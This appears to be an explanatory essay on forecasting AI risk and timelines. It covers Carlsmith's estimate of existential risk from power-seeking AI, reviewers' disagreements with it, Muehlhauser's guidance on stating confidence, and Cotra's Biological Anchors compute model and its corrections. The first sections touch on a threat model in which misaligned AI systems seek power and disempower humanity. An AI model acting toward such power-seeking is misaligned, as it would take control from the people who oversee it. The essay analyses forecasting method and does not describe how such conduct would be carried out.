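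The estimates for the six premises help explain that gap. David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest overall estimate, and Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave one of the highest, at 65%. They nearly agreed about timelines, giving 75% and 77% for the feasibility of APS systems, so more research on timelines would have done almost nothing to bring them together. They disagreed far more about the alignment premise, to which Thorstad gave 0.1% and Kokotajlo 75%, and about the step from trillion-dollar damage to the loss of all human power, to which Thorstad gave 0.5% and Kokotajlo 95%.

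Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament, to have 21 superforecasters review the report. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts with additional superforecasters on a shared platform, and last updated them in May 2023. Their median overall estimate was 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps, giving 80% to feasibility, 90% to incentives and 58% to the premise about alignment. But they gave only 25% to trillion-dollar failures, 5% to the loss of human power, and 40% to that loss being an existential catastrophe.

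Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not far. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He added that the last premise is largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. This is fair, but that premise doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Without it, the superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.5% and Carlsmith's estimates to 5.4%, still a tenfold difference.

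Carlsmith had warned in his report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. Outside reviewers are the obvious remedy, but a weak one if an author gives weight only to the arguments he finds convincing, because the selection may also have shaped what convinces him. Carlsmith accepted part of this point, reasoning that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried.

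A later exercise suggests why reviews like these often fail to get people to agree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics which questions would change their minds. The worried group's top questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would demonstrably seek power in harmful ways. In many cases, settling one group's questions would not persuade the other, so the value of a piece of research, in Hubbard's sense, depends on who will read it. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, mattered little to either group.

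### Whether many premises bias the answer

Several critics thought Carlsmith's method made his number too low. Their objection, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% will give at most 73% to a conclusion with three premises, and at most 35% to the same conclusion split into ten.

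People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where developers are deploying dangerous systems, many other things have probably gone wrong too, so the next failure should seem more likely than it does today. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive.

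Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this objection. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called the report clear and well reasoned but thought 5% "much too low". He reached his own figure of over 77% from only three estimates. He also thought survival, rather than catastrophe, needed many things to go right, so an analyst should multiply the probabilities of the steps to safety instead. Lifland, another reviewer, similarly complained that the report was about avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which one was very unlikely.

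A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that giving disaster a 5% chance by 2070 means being about 95% confident that it won't happen by then, which struck the commenter as "an awful lot of confidence".

Carlsmith discussed these biases in the report. He agreed that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, which makes the product a lower bound. But he pointed out that some outcomes require many things to happen, and an argument with very few premises can hide that. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

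He tried to check his estimate by restating the argument in an appendix. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%, and so did versions phrased in terms of humanity being fine. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he had deliberately kept the versions consistent and admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six premises.

The reviewers' figures offer a slightly better test, because some reviewers gave an overall estimate that they hadn't simply calculated from the parts. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Both gaps are in the direction the critics would predict, but neither proves the critics right, since Kokotajlo may have been counting scenarios that the premises don't cover, and a product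 of medians need not equal the median of the products. Anyone who uses this method should also estimate the conclusion directly and try to explain any difference.

None of these figures is a current forecast. Carlsmith published the 5% in April 2021, and the superforecasters last updated theirs in May 2023. In a November 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. That figure doesn't directly update the 5%, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking. It is also much vaguer, since it could mean 10% or 90%. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Carlsmith wrote after joining Anthropic, argues that society should at least build the means to slow AI down in case stronger evidence shows that this is necessary.

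### Telling readers how much to believe

A reader who sees only "5%" can't tell whether it is a well-tested estimate or a hunch. Carlsmith's comments on his own numbers follow a practice that Muehlhauser (2017) set out in a guide for Open Philanthropy to help readers work out how an analysis should change their views.

Muehlhauser has three main recommendations. Authors should open with a summary of their main conclusions, with links to the sections that argue for them. They should make clear which considerations matter most to those conclusions. And they should indicate throughout how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. Muehlhauser admits that he had not always followed this advice. His report on whether carbohydrates cause obesity didn't make clear that randomized trials mattered most to his conclusions.

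A writer can express confidence as a word, a probability or a range, and the effort should match the importance of the claim. In a report on treatments for insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote only that good sleep "seems likely" to matter for performance, because nothing in the report depended on it. He was more careful about his list of about 70 systematic reviews, which he thought was fairly complete. In a footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind. This is a good use of a number because somebody could search for more reviews and prove him wrong.

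An author can also say how firmly they hold a probability. In one statement, Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This means it would be much more surprised to have to give up the 1% than the 10%.

Muehlhauser lists many kinds of support that an author can declare. A claim might rest on a careful reading of studies that the author is qualified to judge, or on skimming studies that they are not. It might also come from an expert whose opinion they can't easily assess, a simple argument that seems robust, a general intuition about how the world works, or a source they no longer remember but trusted at the time. A few words are often enough to declare the support. In the insomnia report, he introduced a claim about wrist-worn sleep trackers with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)",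 which he notes would rarely appear in a scientific paper. He also warned in that report that his guesses about the cost of trials came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten.

Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness included a table of his probabilities that various species, such as cows and chickens, are conscious. Near the table, he wrote that he didn't have "much reason to believe" that his judgements about consciousness were well-calibrated, and that he had little insight into why he had arrived at these numbers rather than others.

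He also explained how he had made another table, which compared the animals on four factors. He started with intuitive probabilities, asked himself what seemed to be influencing them, and then filled in the factors. A reader could easily have assumed the reverse, that he scored each species on the factors and calculated the probabilities from the scores. He also disclosed that he had held his four main assumptions about consciousness before the investigation and came away more convinced of them. He wrote that this might be because the arguments were good, or because he was as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else.

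These disclosures let readers discount the figures that are intuitions. Readers who reject one of the four assumptions also know to discount whatever depends on it. The disclosures don't make the probabilities more accurate, though, and Muehlhauser wrote that he wasn't sure how to act on uncertainty of this kind.

Transparency takes time. Muehlhauser's extreme example is GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes and gives a source or a reason for nearly every substantive claim. He thinks this is probably more than most analysts should attempt. Less time-consuming habits include giving page numbers, quoting the relevant passage, and sharing data, archived copies of sources, and interview notes.

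### What he asks for when he is paying

Muehlhauser says in the companion post, published as lukeprog, that he is willing to pay for some of the extreme version, especially from researchers he doesn't know well. He might want notes on the support for nearly every substantive claim, with long quotations from the sources, and explicit probabilities for dozens or hundreds of claims. Most researchers have little practice at giving probabilities like these, so he would often fund a forecasting company to supply some of them. He also likes long appendices. Appendices and endnotes make up 83% of his consciousness report by word count.

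Muehlhauser often cares most about a report's transparency, because on many questions all the available evidence is weak. He still wants the strongest evidence available, and before commissioning a report he would typically ask what the best possible evidence would be and how much it would cost to collect. Where it makes sense, he wants a thoughtful cost-benefit analysis. He is usually happy to pay for authors to take calibration training, for example from Hubbard or Good Judgment. He also wants paid reviews of the nearly finished report from outside experts, possibly including some who disagree with the authors.

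Muehlhauser thinks the reports closest to this ideal are GiveWell's reviews and Roodman's studies of the evidence on microfinance, alcohol taxes and prison sentences. He describes Open Philanthropy's reports on the future of AI, and his own report on consciousness, as more speculative, less thorough or both. Roodman could reanalyse other people's data on crime, and GiveWell could read trials of bednets. Carlsmith had no such data for his premises, so his readers have to rely much more on his explanation of why he chose each number.

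## Whether such reports reach the right answer

Biological Anchors is the best known of Muehlhauser's example reports, and enough has happened since 2020 to check several of its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a March 2023 survey in which Biological Anchors was the second most common source people relied on for their AI timelines, after their own reasoning.

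### Computation needed and computation available

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when transformative AI will arrive, treating computation as a key bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that this gives forecasters something concrete to measure. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

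Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra made six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. The lowest estimate, weighted at 5%, is the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The highest, weighted at 10%, is all the computation animals' nervous systems have done during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. An estimate based on the size of the human genome also gets 10%.

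Cotra gave the other three estimates a combined 65%. They assume an AI model that needs roughly as much computation to run as a brain does, and they differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. The longer this "horizon" is, the more computation each training example takes. One that lasts a year takes about 30 million times as much as one that lasts a second. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

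She then forecast how much computation developers could use. In her spreadsheet, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years at first, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Because better algorithms let developers do more with each FLOP, she measured computation as effective compute, the amount used in training multiplied by the gains from those algorithms.

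The model gave about a 46% probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported the chance by 2031 as 10% in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that her timelines had probably shortened again.

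### The input that Cotra studied least

By then the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander describes a debate in which most dates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and later data from Epoch AI put the figure at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's estimate was about 200%, a threefold improvement.

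Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and expected many readers to want a different figure.

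Her caution explains only part of the mistake. Halving every 16 months is growth of about 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far below threefold even without her adjustment. Alexander points to later research that found the speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

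Threefold may itself be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Some estimates say that matching an existing benchmark score gets 16 to 26 times cheaper each year, though they may include gains from things other than better algorithms. Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an analysis in which five well-known refinements to language models together accounted for a factor of less than 1.5. Experts still disagree about this input in 2026, so it was bound to be hard to get right in 2020, but that was a reason to give it a wide range.

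A simplified example shows why this input mattered so much. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate. The wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 12 ÷ 0.556, or 21.6 years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Extra years if the requirement is ten times higher |
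|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, the original assumption | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only algorithms | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| 10.7-fold, correcting everything | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 21.6-fold, with sixfold algorithmic progress | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Unlike an error in the requirement, which adds a fixed delay, an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the original assumption and the full correction.

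But the biological estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. A one-year horizon is about 7.5 orders of magnitude longer than a one-second horizon, a difference that takes more than 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth. In this example, differences between horizons matter more than the correction to algorithms, although Alexander argues that they hardly matter across a gap of 12 orders of magnitude.

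### What it took to reach 2030

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Davidson added this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. He then simulated how long it would take to cross that gap as AI did more of the work of improving chips and algorithms. By Alexander's account, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

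In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data and recalculated the date as about 2030. Alexander presents this date as the result of using the real growth figures, which would support his view that the framework was sound and one parameter was wrong.

Crox's own account is less favourable to that view, because he made two changes. The first was to growth, which he put at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold in the newer data, a wider gap than between Alexander's figures. This change alone moved the projected date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

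Second, he cut the computation needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he used Davidson's curve to work out how much more computation they would need. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and he settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of scenarios.

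The new requirement therefore moved the date at least as much as growth did, and it came from a guess about what existing systems could do, not from biology. Crox calls the change in the requirement the more debatable of the two and says the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence.

Cotra's model needs less correction because its typical compute requirement was lower than Davidson's. In the simplified example, growth of 10.7-fold a year from 2020 reaches 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2032 with no change to the requirement.

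### The case that the method was wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked Biological Anchors in a long 2021 dialogue. He thought the brain and an AI system use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A forecaster who doesn't know how a system works can still average several estimates, but the average will have no connection to reality if none of the estimates does.

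Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late even on her own terms. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers had 30 years to find better ones, and they would be looking hard. Transformative AI could then arrive early if existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or if something new replaced them. She allowed for steady gains in the efficiency of algorithms, but Yudkowsky had in mind inventions that make possible things that earlier methods could not do with any amount of computation.

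Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he saw the report as a tool for informing timelines, and that it was not presented as a complete forecast. This describes the text fairly, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people used the report, since so many relied on it for their timelines.

In 2026, a critic on LessWrong replied to Alexander by taking up Yudkowsky's argument and extending it to what the critic called "report-based epistemology". The critic accepts that rough estimates of the kind Hubbard teaches often work. If an estimate multiplies five numbers and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel, and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one number is off by a factor of a million, the answer will be off by about that much too, however carefully the author researched the other four.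 The critic thinks long reports can compare malaria charities, where each part of the question is fairly familiar, but fail on questions where one part is a complete mystery.

The critic's example of lost contact with reality is the evolution estimate, in which nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for more than 90% of the computation. The critic thinks Cotra should have realized from this that the number had nothing to do with how humans evolved. Alexander anticipates this objection. He argues that the extreme estimates cancel out, and that using only the most plausible estimate, which assumes a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same answer. The critic isn't reassured, because a process that produces absurd estimates at both ends may have produced the middle one in the same way.

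Moderate errors can also add up to a large one. Five errors of a factor of two make an estimate wrong by a factor of 32 if they all point the same way. The critic estimates that the United States has about 6,000 car dealerships, but the true figure is about 60,000. None of the five factors in the estimate was wildly wrong. The critic assumed too many salespeople per dealership, too little time per sale and no idle hours, and all three mistakes lowered the answer. Alexander describes the same problem in Biological Anchors, where the smaller errors "unfortunately all shared the same direction" as the large one.

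In the discussion that followed, one commenter told an old story about a retired engineer who walks around a broken machine for an hour, marks the fault with chalk, and charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter compared a 169-page report with graphs and equations to the $5 mark, since any bureaucracy can pay for one, and thought such reports tend to reach conclusions that don't shock the people who commissioned them. That last claim is hard to test. Cotra's median estimate implied that the world would be transformed within her readers' lifetimes, which shocked many people in 2020, but perhaps not many at Open Philanthropy.

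Another commenter contradicts Muehlhauser's advice to be bold. In 2015 the commenter's employer wanted a forecast of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the commenter explained this in the introduction, gave no number, and drew a flowchart of how to respond to different events. A company can use such a flowchart, but a funder still has to act on some probability, even if it never states one.

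### An error in the inputs or in the method

Alexander doesn't deny that the report's conclusion was wrong, or that misjudging one parameter can ruin a project. He argues that the report got the hard parts right. In his view, progress has come largely from computation and has been smooth enough to measure, and a forecaster using the right growth rates in 2020 would have published a date that still looked good six years later. He also sees no sign of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected.

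The critic grants that models that reason at length before answering are not quite a paradigm shift, but thinks they are the kind of thing Yudkowsky was talking about. The critic says these models explain why progress sped up even though GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon becomes expensive and barely changes the long-run trend. Yudkowsky was right that the date would move earlier, whichever of them is correct about the reason.

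Alexander judges the corrected model by its agreement with current forecasts. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, and the forecasts aren't independent of Biological Anchors. Some forecasters formed their views by adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet. One of them recalled changing each parameter to a more plausible value and getting a median of about 2030. A reader asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, its users didn't admit that they had started from intuition.

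In another discussion, a commenter wrote that changing only the computation requirement, while keeping Cotra's growth rates, also brings the median to about 2030. Two different corrections therefore give the same date, so readers can't tell from the date which input was wrong.

The dispute differs between the two halves of the model. Researchers can measure growth in effective compute every year, though only imperfectly, and on that half Alexander is right that Cotra made a correctable mistake. Her openness helped others correct it. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that her forecast for algorithms had very little support, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

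Nobody can check the computation requirement until someone builds the system, and the critics are right that careful work on the biology didn't make it much less of a guess. Later forecasters have mostly stopped trying to derive it from biology. The *AI 2027* team's December 2025 model still uses effective compute, but it sets the requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. That model also put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous one, mainly because the team changed how it represents AI's contribution to research. New data had a smaller effect.

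Hobbhahn's other criticism, the most useful for anyone writing such a report, is that Cotra entered the rates of progress as single values, which made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. In the simplified example, a range of growth rates from 2.5-fold to 12-fold would have spread the date from 2031 to 2050, even without any uncertainty about biology. Cotra would have seen from this in 2020 that the part she had studied least could move her answer by two decades.

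### How other forecasters did

Cotra's misses look smaller beside those of most people who forecast the same things. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions on several of her inputs. Although the forecasters had two more years of evidence than she did, they expected much slower growth in spending. Their median for the most expensive training run of 2024 was below the roughly $50 million that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 had already cost in 2022. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090.

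People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior and with short timelines, forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on business and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

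Cotra came third of the 421. Her rank is weak evidence about her 2050 median, because forecasters can extrapolate from recent scores to predict one year ahead, without estimating what transformative AI requires. But it makes it harder to blame the miss on poor forecasting skill.

The revenue forecasts seem to have been wrong for much the same reason as Cotra's model, which is that the growth rate was too low. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but even from the later figure of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have produced only $19.2 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI notes that these respondents underestimated revenue even though they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.
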